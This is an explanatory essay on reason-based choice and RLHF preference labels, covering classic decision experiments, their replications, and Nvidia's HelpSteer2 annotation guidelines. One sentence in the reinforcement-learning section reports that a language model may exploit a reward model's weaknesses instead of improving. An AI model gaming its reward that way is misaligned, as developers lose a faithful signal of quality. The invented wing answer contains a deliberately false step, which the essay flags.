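# Reason-based choice in human feedback: do annotators pick the answer that is easiest to justify?

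## What a preference label is and what reason-based choice says

Reason-based choice is a psychological account of how people make hard decisions. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, proposed that someone torn between two options looks for reasons and takes the option they can justify to themselves or to other people, which may not be the one they value most. Their examples were everyday choices about apartments, cameras, holidays and small bets.

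This account now matters for how companies build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models partly on the choices of annotators, who are paid to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers treat each pick as evidence of quality, meaning how good the answer would look to a judge who applied the developer's standard with enough time and knowledge. Annotators often lack both. If they settle hard cases by picking the answer that is easier to defend, their picks in those cases measure ease of defense instead of quality. Hiring more annotators will not average out the error, because they will tend to err in the same direction.

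### From one choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then train it to imitate answers that people have written, and after that they use people's comparisons between answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that imitation is not enough because tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct response to copy, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

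The process starts with a prompt and two answers to it, from one model or two. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, the question is who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person comparing the two answers preferred GPT-4's.

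That choice is a preference label. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes the format as a prompt, a pair of responses, and a mark for which response is preferred. The label doesn't record the reason for the choice, so the person in the PRISM example would have left the same mark whether they knew that Ramaphosa was right, liked the fuller answer, or trusted the careful tone.

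Next, the developer trains a reward model on a large number of labels. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with a component that outputs one number, the score. Training adjusts the model until the answers annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they didn't choose. The model can then score answers that no annotator has seen.

Finally, the developer uses the scores to train the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, Liu and colleagues warn, the language model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. One shortcut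 is to leave the language model unchanged, generate several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the top score. Another is direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the labels.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, the chance that an annotator chooses A is

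P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Out of 100 annotators, about 73 should choose A and 27 B. With no gap the split is 50–50, and with a gap of 2 it is 88–12. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same split as 2 and 1, since only the difference matters, so the labels cannot determine how good an answer is in absolute terms.

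A developer uses the formula in reverse, starting from the observed choices and finding the scores that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A, the best estimate of the gap between the two scores is about 1. In practice few pairs get 100 labels, so the reward model has to pool evidence across pairs, using features that answers share. The simplest version is a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. If annotators keep choosing the answer with numbered steps, numbered steps get a positive weight.

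The formula rests on two assumptions. Each answer to a given prompt has its own score, regardless of which answer it is compared with, and the odds of a choice depend only on the gap between the scores. The 27 annotators who chose B count as noise. How easily an annotator could explain a choice affects the odds only if it changes the scores.

### Where human comparisons still count in 2026

Much current training doesn't use annotators' preferences. For mathematics and code, developers use automatic checks, such as whether the final number is right or whether the program passes its tests. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call this the method of choice for teaching models to reason. For open-ended tasks, such as answering medical or legal questions, developers increasingly write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. An AI judge decides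 whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks that can't be checked automatically. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has moved a long way towards rubrics. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped the conventional reward model for hard-to-check tasks. The network that writes the answers also judges them, using rubric-guided data and only a small set of human annotations.

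Other developers still collect comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the data used in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family, but doesn't give an amount. Google Cloud also lets customers tune models on human comparisons, for subjective preferences that are hard to define in other ways.

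So human comparisons are now used mostly where an answer can't be checked, which is also where an annotator is most likely to face a choice with no obvious winner. *JudgmentBench* also cites work that uses preference data indirectly, to train the systems that write rubrics. Plesner and colleagues treat AI judges, like human annotators, as imperfect substitutes for a perfect judge that nobody has, each with its own biases.

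### Two accounts of choice

Shafir and colleagues started from two largely separate traditions. In one, economists and decision researchers assign a number to each option and explain choice as picking the option with the highest number. This value-based tradition includes expected utility theory, which describes how an ideally rational person would choose under uncertainty, and prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose. It also includes the Bradley–Terry model, which adds random error to the values.

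Historians and lawyers explain a decision, such as an American president's during the Cuban missile crisis, by setting out the considerations for and against each option and asking which ones prevailed. Shafir and colleagues brought this style of explanation into the laboratory, where value-based models had dominated.

The two accounts differ mainly in what makes a choice hard. Numbers are easy to compare, but reasons may share no scale. If one apartment is cheaper and another is closer to campus, a student can't work out from those two facts how many dollars a minute of walking is worth. On the reason-based account, the student then looks for another consideration to settle the choice, and it may have little to do with how good either apartment is. One of them might clearly beat a third apartment on the list, or be the middle option, which feels safe to defend. The wording of the question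 can matter too, since being asked which option to reject brings faults to mind and being asked which to choose brings merits to mind. A plain value-based account doesn't allow for these effects, and the 1993 paper's experiments make use of that difference.

The underlying disagreement is about whether people have a preference before anyone asks for one. Liu and colleagues describe the reward as an unobserved quantity that labels help to infer. Shafir and colleagues thought that people often have no well-established values to infer, and that they construct a preference when asked for one. Answers can still differ in quality, and GPT-4's answer about South Africa was right whatever the annotator felt. But the annotator may have had no settled valuation of the two answers for the label to measure, even noisily.

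Shafir and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their account. They used "reasons" for any factor or motive that affects a decision, including ones the chooser cannot articulate or even recognise. They needed this broad definition because people often give false explanations of their choices, but it means that researchers cannot identify the real reasons just by asking. A worse problem is that almost anything can count as a reason, so any decision can be made to look reasonable afterwards, and an account that fits every possible choice makes no predictions.

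Shafir and colleagues also limited the scope of their reason-based account. Some choices come from an immediate feeling and others from routine, and an analysis of reasons may not help explain either. Reasons matter once a person has discarded the weaker options and still cannot decide. Shafir and colleagues offered the account as a source of new hypotheses, not a replacement for value-based models, and wrote that reason-based accounts can often be translated into formal ones. To challenge the Bradley–Terry model of preference labels, a study would therefore have to show that annotators' reasons lead them away from the better answer, not just that they have reasons.

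### Justifiability and its three cases

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had already worked on the problem that explaining choices by reasons can be empty. If someone buys a loaf because it tastes good, we can say that the buyer valued it more or that a tasty loaf is easy to justify, but the second explanation adds nothing to the first. Reasons help explain a choice only when they do more than mirror the buyer's values. The choice should also be hard to settle on the merits, and simple enough that a researcher can list the available reasons in advance.

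Simonson distinguished between justifying a choice to oneself, out of self-esteem or to avoid regret, and justifying it to others who will judge it, such as a boss or a spouse. When someone does not know what those other people care about, the safest reason is one that looks like a plain fact and holds up whatever those people prefer.

The justifiability of an answer is how easily an annotator can defend choosing it with a reason they can see and state. This is narrower than "reasons" in the 1993 sense. If an annotator tends to choose the left-hand answer without noticing, the answer's position is a reason in that sense because it affects the decision, but it does not make the answer easier to defend.

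An invented pair shows how the terms fit together. The prompt asks how an aeroplane's wing produces lift.

- **Answer A** is correct and hedged. Explanations differ in emphasis, it begins, but mainly the wing turns air downwards, the air pushes back, and the pressure above the wing is lower than the pressure below. It adds that the popular story about air "catching up" is probably mistaken.
- **Answer B** is confident and wrong. It has three numbered steps. The top of the wing is curved, so air going over it has further to travel. That air must reach the back edge at the same moment as the air underneath. It therefore moves faster, and faster air has lower pressure.

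Step two is false. The two streams need not arrive together, and on a lifting wing the upper one arrives first. So A has higher quality. B is more assertive, meaning more confidently worded, regardless of whether it is correct. B probably also seems more legible, meaning easier to follow and check, though it is really only easier to follow. B is also more justifiable for an annotator who knows no aerodynamics, because she can reasonably write "B explains the mechanism step by step, A never quite commits" in a comment box. To defend A equally well, she would have to know what is wrong with step two.

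Justifiability can line up with quality in three ways.

1. *The better answer is also easier to defend.* Give the pair to an aeronautical engineer. "Step two is false" beats anything one could offer on B's behalf, and the engineer picks A. Reasons and quality agree, as with the tasty loaf, and the label points the right way.
2. *The answers are equally good and the more defensible one wins.* Replace B with a version that has A's correct content in three firm steps, and suppose that the developer's standard gives no credit for firmness. Either pick is fine, so no annotator has made a mistake. But if 80 in 100 break the tie towards the firm version, the Bradley–Terry model turns that into a gap of about 1.4 where the true gap is zero.
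3. *The worse answer wins because it is easier to defend.* The annotator without aerodynamics picks the original B over A. This label is simply wrong.

An audit against expert judgement would catch only the wrong label in the last case. If annotators always broke ties in favour of firm wording, each label would pass the audit, but the reward model would still learn to score firm wording higher. As the engineer's case shows, how easy an answer is to justify depends on who is choosing as well as on the text, so the same pair can be harmless with one pool of annotators and misleading with another.

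The word "because" in the last case could mean two things. An annotator might choose B because she believes it. A value-based account covers this choice, because she took the answer that looked best to her but misjudged its quality. Or she might suspect that A is closer to the truth, be unable to say why, and choose B because she can justify that choice. Only this second annotator is doing what Shafir and colleagues described, but both give the same label. Better knowledge would fix the first annotator's mistake, while the second might only need permission to go with her suspicion. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change how much people need to justify their choices while keeping the options the same, as Simonson did by telling some of his subjects to expect to defend their choices to others.

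## The experiments behind reason-based choice and their replications

Shafir and colleagues based their account on six groups of experiments, each showing people breaking a rule that a simple value-based model has to obey. Such a result is evidence against value-based models only if other researchers can replicate it, and evidence for reason-based choice only if nothing simpler explains it. Few of the six groups meet both conditions. Almost none of the choices, such as which gift or holiday a student would prefer, had a right answer, so the experiments can show inconsistency but not error.

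### Breaking a tie between equal gifts

Paul Slovic ran the earliest of these experiments in 1975. He showed people two gift packages, each with cash and a coupon book. Package B held $20 in cash and $18 in coupons. Package A held $32 in cash, and Slovic left its coupon value blank. Each person filled in the amount that would make the packages equally attractive, say $10. A week later, they chose between the packages they had equated. Slovic also asked whether cash or coupons mattered more to them.

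If two packages are worth the same to someone, a value-based model predicts that they are equally likely to choose either. The amounts people filled in implied that they were indifferent between the packages, but 88% chose the one that was better on the attribute they considered more important. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. Slovic found the same pattern with college applicants, car tyres, baseball players and routes to work. The effect violates procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference.

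Slovic thought people were breaking the tie in a way they could explain, and Shafir and colleagues agreed. "Cash matters more to me and A has more cash" is a better reason than "I picked the one on the right".

But the packages may never have been equally valuable to the people choosing. Someone filling in the blank may reason that A has $12 more in cash, so it should have about $12 less in coupons. That treats a dollar of coupons as worth a dollar of cash, so anyone who much prefers cash will value the resulting package A more than B and choose it for that reason. Psychologists call this kind of explanation compatibility, because people give more weight to information that fits the task. Naming a dollar amount makes them think about exchange rates, while picking a package makes them think about what matters most, and they don't need a justification to do either.

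Slovic found the same result in five kinds of choice, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Independent replications are harder to find. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which laboratories in many countries tried to replicate 28 published findings, tested a different part of the 1993 paper.

### Awarding and denying custody

In the original version of the custody problem, 170 people imagined serving on a jury that had to give one parent sole custody of a child. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work, had minor health problems and led an extremely active social life. Half the people chose which parent to award custody, and the other half chose which parent to deny it.

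Because awarding custody to one of two parents means denying it to the other, the share awarding custody to B and the share denying it to B should add up to 100%. They added up to 119%, because 64% awarded B custody and 55% denied it. A holiday problem gave a similar result. Among people picking a holiday, 67% chose a resort with gorgeous beaches, very cold water and no nightlife, while 48% of those cancelling a holiday dropped that resort. Both results violate procedure invariance.

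Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, explained the pattern by compatibility, meaning that merits count more when people choose and faults count more when they reject. An option with many merits and many faults is therefore both chosen and rejected disproportionately often.

Replications have failed to reproduce this result. Many Labs 2 gave the custody problem to about 7,900 people. In that study, 45.5% awarded custody to Parent B and 47.6% denied it, a total of 93%, so the small effect was in the opposite direction from the original. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication of all eight of Shafir's original problems with 1,026 online workers. Two problems, both about lotteries, reproduced the 1993 results, two showed the reverse, and four showed no clear effect. The custody total was 102%. FORRT's *Choosing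 versus rejecting*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists both attempts as failures.

Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the words had changed meaning. They asked people to rate each attribute from −5 to 5. "Average working hours", meant to be neutral, scored about 2, so the parent meant to be average now seemed attractive. They then wrote two versions of the custody problem with attributes chosen from the new ratings. In one, 71% chose the parent with more pros and cons when asked whom to award custody, and 57% chose that same parent when asked whom to deny it. In the other, the figures were 67% and 52%. Each version had more than 550 participants and a registered plan. Shafir and Cheek also reported that they could no longer reproduce the 1993 result with the original wording.

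In *On the process and value of direct close replications*, Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025) pointed out that this fixed only one of the eight problems. Shafir and Cheek no longer have the original ratings, so nobody can check how much the meanings changed. And if researchers can blame any failed replication on words whose meanings have changed, it is hard to say what would refute the claim.

The effect is probably real for options that a researcher has carefully balanced. For materials that nobody has pretested, the failed replications are a better guide than the original experiments. A language model's answers are an extreme case of such materials.

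The explanation is also in dispute. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, compares Shafir's account with two others:

- Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997 that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection. The differences between options therefore count for more when they choose.
- Chen and Proctor proposed in 2017 that rejecting is simply harder, so people do it less accurately.

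The second explanation does not depend on reasons. Suppose 70% of people prefer Parent B, and everyone asked to choose picks the parent they prefer. If people make more mistakes when asked to reject, perhaps only 60% reject the other parent and 40% reject B. The shares choosing and rejecting B then add up to 110%, and the extra 10 percentage points come entirely from mistakes.

But noise can only move a 70–30 split towards 50–50, not past it, so it can't make a majority reject the parent whom a majority would choose. Wedell's account can't explain such a reversal either, if all that changes is how large the differences seem. In the 1993 custody problem, 55% of about 85 people denied custody to that parent, but the group was too small to rule out an even split. In Shafir and Cheek's first updated problem, the figure was 57% of 280, a little over two standard errors above half. This is the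 best evidence here for compatibility over noise, but it is a single result from one problem.

Even compatibility doesn't require people to look for a justification, because being asked what to reject may simply draw their attention to faults. Wedell does give justification a role, but he proposes that the need to justify a choice strengthens people's preference for the option they already find better. If he is right, asking annotators for reasons could sometimes improve their labels.

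### Putting off a hard choice

Sometimes people can avoid choosing. Tversky and Shafir (1992) showed people a list of 12 gambles, then let them choose between two or pay $1 to add a third, drawn at random from the list. Some people got a hard choice, between a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35, while others got an easy one, between a 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14. A parallel problem used student apartments. One cost $290 a month and was 25 minutes from campus. The other cost more and was either much closer or no closer.

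Averaged over gambles and apartments, 64% asked for another option when the choice was hard and 40% when it was easy. This contradicts a value-based model, which predicts that people will pay to search only if they expect to find something better than the best option they already have. Under that model, people with the hard pair should have searched no more often than people with the easy pair, because both pairs included the 65% chance of $15 and the hard pair added an option that some people liked even more.

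The best-known version involves CD players in a one-day sale. When the shop offered only a popular Sony for $99, 66% of students said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When it also offered a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% waited. A third group saw the Sony next to an inferior Aiwa at $105, and only 24% waited. The rise in waiting from 34% to 46% violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't increase the share of an option that was already there.

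Shafir and colleagues explained that a good deal is a reason to buy, but two good deals give no reason to prefer one over the other. A shopper could also infer from two bargains in one shop that bargains might be common, which would make waiting sensible. This can't explain why people in the gamble study kept searching, because they had already seen the whole list. Tversky and Shafir also ran a study with real prizes and no option to wait, in which they offered 80 students $1.50 or the chance to swap it for a pen. When the only prize was a metal pen, 75% swapped, but only 47% swapped at all when they could choose between that pen and a pair of plastic ones.

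So inference from the menu is an unlikely explanation, but the effort of choosing is harder to rule out. Each prize sold for a little over $2, about 50 cents more than the cash. Someone might reasonably decide that an extra 50 cents isn't worth the effort of working out whether one metal pen is better than two plastic ones. A value-based model that includes the effort of thinking can explain this without assuming that people need to justify their choices.

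The evidence comes mainly from the original researchers and their collaborators. Redelmeier and Shafir found similar effects when expert physicians made hypothetical medical decisions, so the pattern is at least not limited to students or to choices about cheap pens. An annotator whose form includes a "no preference" button can similarly avoid choosing. Under either explanation, she may press it because the comparison is hard, even when one answer is much better.

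### Adding a third option

Adding a clearly worse option can also make a similar, better one more popular. Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered one group a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plainly less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46%. This attraction effect violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should not increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

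With just over 100 people in each group, the famous pen result doesn't reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the result of a study of microwave ovens does. When people chose between a $110 Emerson and a $180 Panasonic, 43% chose the Panasonic. When a $200 Panasonic at a smaller discount was added, 60% chose the $180 model.

In the compromise effect, the added option is extreme instead of inferior. One group chose between Minolta cameras at $170 and $240 and split evenly. When a second group could also choose a $470 model, 57% took the $240 camera and the rest split about equally between the other two. The rise from 50% to 57% is small enough to be chance, but the $170 camera's share fell much further, from about half to just over a fifth. The $470 model therefore drew people away from the cheapest camera, whereas if each person were simply maximising value, it should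 have drawn mostly from the $240 one, whose buyers are willing to pay for a better camera.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the preference between two options shouldn't depend on which other options are available. On the reason-based account, adding the worse pen gives people a reason to choose the better one ("at least this one is better than that one"), and the middle camera is easy to defend against the options on either side of it. People who thought aloud while choosing mentioned reasons like these, and Simonson had found that the attraction effect grew when people expected to justify their choices.

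Other explanations don't involve reasons. Hedgcock and Rao (2009) list several from the literature on the attraction effect. The added option may increase the weight people give to the attribute on which it and its neighbour both do well, which favours the neighbour. It may also change how good the original options seem, much as a grey square looks lighter against black. Another explanation draws on prospect theory. Tversky and Simonson themselves wrote a formal model that compares each option with every other and selects the winner by its relative advantages and disadvantages. The model reproduces both effects without anyone having to state a reason. Inference from the menu matters less for the cameras, because the participants had already seen all the relevant models.

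### The dispute over numbers

Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) described the results of earlier tests of the attraction effect as mixed, though they concluded that the effect was real. The main challenge came two decades later, when Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) noticed in *The Limits of Attraction* that almost every successful demonstration had described its options by numbers alone. A television, for example, might be described by a picture quality of 7.3 and a price of $390, whereas shoppers usually judge the picture by looking at it.

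They ran 38 studies. In one, 507 people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a third gamble that was clearly worse than the risky one. When the chances of winning appeared as percentages, adding the worse gamble raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When the chances appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. A study of televisions found a similar contrast. When picture quality was given as a number, adding a bad television raised the share of the similar but better one from 33% to 57%. When photographs showed the picture quality, that share fell from 53% to 35%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant and didn't recur in a much larger follow-up.

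The effect appeared in four of five tests that used only numbers, but in none of the 27 studies in which people could see, taste or read about at least one attribute without a number. Those 27 included a rerun of the Cross pen study with 518 people, although their choices were hypothetical.

The tests most relevant to model answers described the options in words. An earlier researcher had reported a large attraction effect with short descriptions of restaurants, such as one with superb food, curt waiters and dirty tablecloths. Frederick and colleagues tried this with 199 people and found no effect. Adding a restaurant worse than the target moved the target's share only from 47% to 49%. They also reran an older study that described products with both numerical ratings and words. The effect appeared with the original materials but disappeared when they removed the numbers and kept the words.

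Simonson published a reply the same year, and so did Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who had first demonstrated the effect in 1982. Huber, Payne and Puto argued that the effect was always meant as a test of a principle of rational choice, and that it still appears, but only when people are torn between the two main options and can easily see that the added option is worse than the one it resembles. Simonson argued that a study in which people don't notice this relation isn't a fair test, and that researchers would learn more by asking what drives the effect than by counting successful and failed replications.

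The replies explain some of the failures better than others. People may be unsure which of two bowls of fruit or two film posters is worse, and some may even prefer the one meant to be worse. But in another of Frederick and colleagues' gamble studies, the worse gamble had the same 28% chance of winning as the similar one beside it and paid $30 instead of $33. When the chances were shown as wheels, the two wheels were identical, so anyone could see which gamble was worse. With 791 participants, the effect was strong when the chances were shown as numbers (21% to 37%) and absent when they were shown as wheels (34% to 35%).

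On either side's view, the attraction effect can't arise in most of the comparisons annotators make, because they involve only two answers. It might arise when an annotator ranks four or five answers to one prompt, but only if she can see at a glance that one answer is worse than another in every way that matters. With long prose she usually can't. One answer may explain the mechanism better, another may have a more useful example, and a third may have an error in its last paragraph that she doesn't notice.

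Many developers ask annotators to rate accuracy, clarity and so on before they give an overall preference. These ratings attach numbers to the answers, which could create a context effect that the answers alone would not. Frederick and colleagues tested rating with photographs of television pictures. When people rated the pictures before choosing, adding a bad television raised the share of the television most like it from 34% to 41%. When they rated the pictures afterwards, there was no significant effect. A matching study, in which people estimated the chances shown on a wheel, found no significant effect in either order, so the evidence is suggestive but thin.

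### Not knowing which reason applies

Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The holiday was bought by 54% of those who imagined passing and 57% of those who imagined failing. But among those who imagined that the result was still two days away, only 32% bought it, and 61% paid a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until they knew.

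This is the disjunction effect. Students who passed can treat the holiday as a reward and those who failed can treat it as a consolation, but those who don't know their result have no single reason to go. Under Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, if you would do something whichever way an event turns out, you should do it without knowing the outcome. Most students seemed to be paying for information that wouldn't change their decision.

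A second problem used a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The same 98 students answered three versions over several weeks. After winning a first round, 69% agreed to play again, compared with 59% after losing it and 36% when they didn't know the result. Tversky and Shafir then raised both outcomes of the first round by $400, so that nobody could be behind. With this change, 73% of those who didn't know the result agreed to play again, about the same share as among those who knew it. Shafir and colleagues took this as support for their account, since "I can't end up behind" is a good reason to play whatever happened in the first round.

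FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* lists one replication, by Ziano and colleagues in 2021, and records the outcome as mixed. The Hawaii result replicated, but the repeated-gamble result did not. The Hawaii effect was slightly stronger than in the original study, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.30 compared with 0.22.

That combination is awkward because the Hawaii problem is the weaker evidence for reasons. Different students answered each version, so we can't tell from the percentages how many individuals broke the sure-thing principle. Shafir and colleagues reported that a third of another group, who answered both the pass and fail versions, made different decisions depending on the result. If that group was otherwise like the rest, as few as 39% of students might buy either way, not far above the 32% who bought without knowing the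 result.

The 61% who paid to wait are also less puzzling than they look. About 30% paid the $5 even when they already knew the result. Together with the third whose decision depended on the result, and for whom waiting made sense, they could bring the total to 63%. A larger violation is also possible, but it isn't needed to explain the figures.

The gamble problem doesn't have this weakness, since each student answered every version. About 40% accepted the second gamble both after winning the first and after losing it, and 65% of those students rejected it when they didn't know the result. This finding would be good evidence if it replicated, but prospect theory could still explain it another way. People who don't know whether they are up or down may judge the second gamble on its own and be put off by the possible $100 loss. If they know they are at least $300 ahead, that loss matters less.

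Shafir and Tversky also reported a disjunction effect in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Eighty people playing for money cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. The most natural explanation may be that people hope for mutual cooperation while it is still possible, but that hope does little to justify cooperating.

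### Worthless extras and other people's reasons

The last group of experiments tested features that should make no difference. Simonson, Carmon and O'Curry offered shoppers two comparable brands of cake mix. Adding the right to buy a collector's plate, which most people didn't want, cut one brand's share from 31% to 14%. The offer was free, and nobody had to buy the plate. In a value-based model, a free option that people can ignore is never worth less than zero, so it shouldn't make the cake mix less attractive. In a related study, people judged it harder to justify choosing brands with useless bonuses. Most people who passed over the brand with the bonus also mentioned, while thinking aloud, that they didn't need the bonus.

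Shoppers may instead take the bonus as a sign of something else, perhaps that the product is weak and needs help to sell. Shafir and colleagues answered that such promotions are common and that there was no evidence that people judge quality by them. Their answer is reasonable but doesn't rule out this explanation.

In another study, Simonson and colleagues told 113 business students that they would share a questionnaire with an earlier respondent to save paper, so the students could see that someone had already chosen Northwestern's MBA programme over UCLA's. When the earlier respondent gave no reason, 43% of the students also chose Northwestern. When the respondent had written "I have many relatives in the Chicago area", 23% did.

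On the reason-based account, a reason that doesn't apply to you counts against the option. But the comparison lacks a group that saw no earlier choice. Without a stated reason, students could take the earlier choice as a sign that Northwestern was better, and reading about the relatives removed that sign. The irrelevant reason itself may not have put students off Northwestern, and the drop from 43% to 23% may only show how much a stranger's unexplained choice influences people. No replication of either study comes up in the later disputes, so both remain suggestive.

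### Which results to rely on

The attraction effect is the safest of the six findings for showing that some simple value-based models are wrong, as long as the options are presented as numbers. Even its critics found it in four of five such tests, with large shifts in choices. The Hawaii problem also replicates, but it is much weaker evidence of a violated principle than the percentages suggest.

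Choosing and rejecting can give different results, as Shafir and Cheek confirmed with updated problems, but we should not expect the difference in untested material. Deferral under conflict is plausible and is supported by several kinds of choice, though the effort of choosing could explain much of it. The repeated gamble result is best left out until someone reproduces it. The findings on worthless extras and irrelevant reasons are interesting leads that need better controls.

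The prominence effect is the closest to an annotator's task, since it involves two nearly tied options, one of which is better on a visible attribute. The effect is also large, and Slovic found it in several domains. But his gift packages were numbers on a page, like the televisions that produced the attraction effect, and compatibility explains the result about as well as reasons do. A good hypothesis based on the effect is that when two prose answers seem about equally good, annotators will pick the one that does better on whatever they consider most important. We can't tell from these experiments whether they would do so because they need a reason.

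## Why comparing two answers sends annotators looking for a reason

An annotator who clearly prefers one answer can pick it without looking for a reason. She has to look for one when the two answers seem about equally good but she must still choose, or when someone may ask her to defend her choice. Designers of labelling tasks often create both conditions deliberately, because they want annotators to read carefully.

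### The HelpSteer2 instructions

Nvidia published one such task in detail in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), along with the preference labels and annotation guidelines. Scale AI supplied the annotators and assigned three to five of them to each pair of answers. Annotators first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote a justification in a free-text box.

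Annotators could reject both answers as invalid, but they couldn't call them equal. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. That is sensible, since a developer learns nothing from "equal" if the annotator only skimmed. But annotators who read closely and found no difference also had to choose. Some annotators wrote in the box that the two answers were equal, even though they had just marked one as better.

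The guidelines rank four criteria, and the higher one wins when they conflict:

1. **Instruction following.** The answer should do everything the prompt asks, including any format it specifies.
2. **Correctness.** Accurate and complete answers beat wrong, misleading or incomplete ones.
3. **Formatting.** If the prompt doesn't ask for a format, the better-formatted answer wins.
4. **Clarity.** Answers that are easier to understand or better written win, and needless length counts against an answer.

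If two answers are otherwise equal, the annotator should prefer the shorter one. This gives her a reason for almost any choice, however close.

This looks like what Slovic's subjects did when they chose between gift packages they had valued equally. But Slovic's subjects did it unprompted, while Nvidia's annotators were following instructions, so the annotators' behaviour is weaker evidence about how people naturally choose. Their choices may also be right, since by Nvidia's standard the better formatted of two equally correct answers is the better answer.

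An annotator may judge two answers "equally correct" because she checked both and found no errors, or because she didn't check and noticed none. In the invented pair about aeroplane wings, the confident answer B rests on a false second step. If the annotator misses the error, both answers look correct and both address the question, so she decides on formatting and picks B for its numbered steps. She has followed the ranking faithfully and can write a good justification for her choice, but she has picked the wrong answer.

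The guidelines partly protect against this. They tell annotators to search the internet when they are unsure about correctness, and to prefer answers that challenge a false premise in the question or express uncertainty when the question has no definite answer. An annotator who suspects that the cautious answer is better can more easily justify choosing it by citing these rules.

The guidelines would only partly help with the wing question. It has a definite answer, so A gets no credit for hedging. A search would probably expose the false step, but the guidelines call for one only when the annotator is unsure, and a confident explanation may make her feel sure.

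The scale for rating how much better one answer is has a related problem. An annotator should choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, but also when the two differ greatly in readability and formatting. Both cases get a 3, so a developer can't tell from the number alone whether the losing answer was false or just badly laid out.

The worked examples in the guidelines also show annotators what counts as an acceptable reason. In one, two correct answers explain photosynthesis, the first with numbered stages and bullet points and the second in plain paragraphs. The sample justification calls the first slightly better for its style, formatting and additional facts. In another, two short answers describe the benefits of renewable energy. The sample justification says that they take slightly different angles, but that "one could consider" the first better because it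 says more about the transition to renewables. That weak reason supports a label of "better", a step above "slightly better".

### How many comparisons are close

More than half of the comparisons Nvidia kept were close. For each pair of answers, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result to a whole number. They discarded the 10% of pairs where even those three labels were far apart. Of the remaining pairs, about 33% showed a slight preference and 22% scored zero because the annotators had split. Before this filtering, agreement between annotators was 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

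Wang and colleagues left the zeros out of the training data, which removes many of the closest calls, but only those on which annotators disagreed. If annotators share a habit, such as choosing the tidier answer when two seem equal in substance, they will agree and their labels will stay in the data.

The closest parallel to Slovic's experiment is the set of pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness score. In 45.5% of these pairs, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one answer. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings do. On a five-point scale, two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is a little better. Across the whole dataset, preferences also had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores.

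Alternatively, annotators may have seen no difference in helpfulness and broken the tie on something secondary, such as layout or length. The guidelines instructed them to do this, and the form had no option to decline. The 45.5% is consistent with both explanations. If the winning answers tended to have higher correctness scores, that would favour finer discrimination, whereas winners that were just as correct but tidier or shorter would favour tie-breaking.

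Rounding is another possible explanation. Each helpfulness score is an average of several annotators' ratings. If averages of 2.7 and 3.3 are both rounded to 3, the scores no longer show a difference that was present in the ratings.

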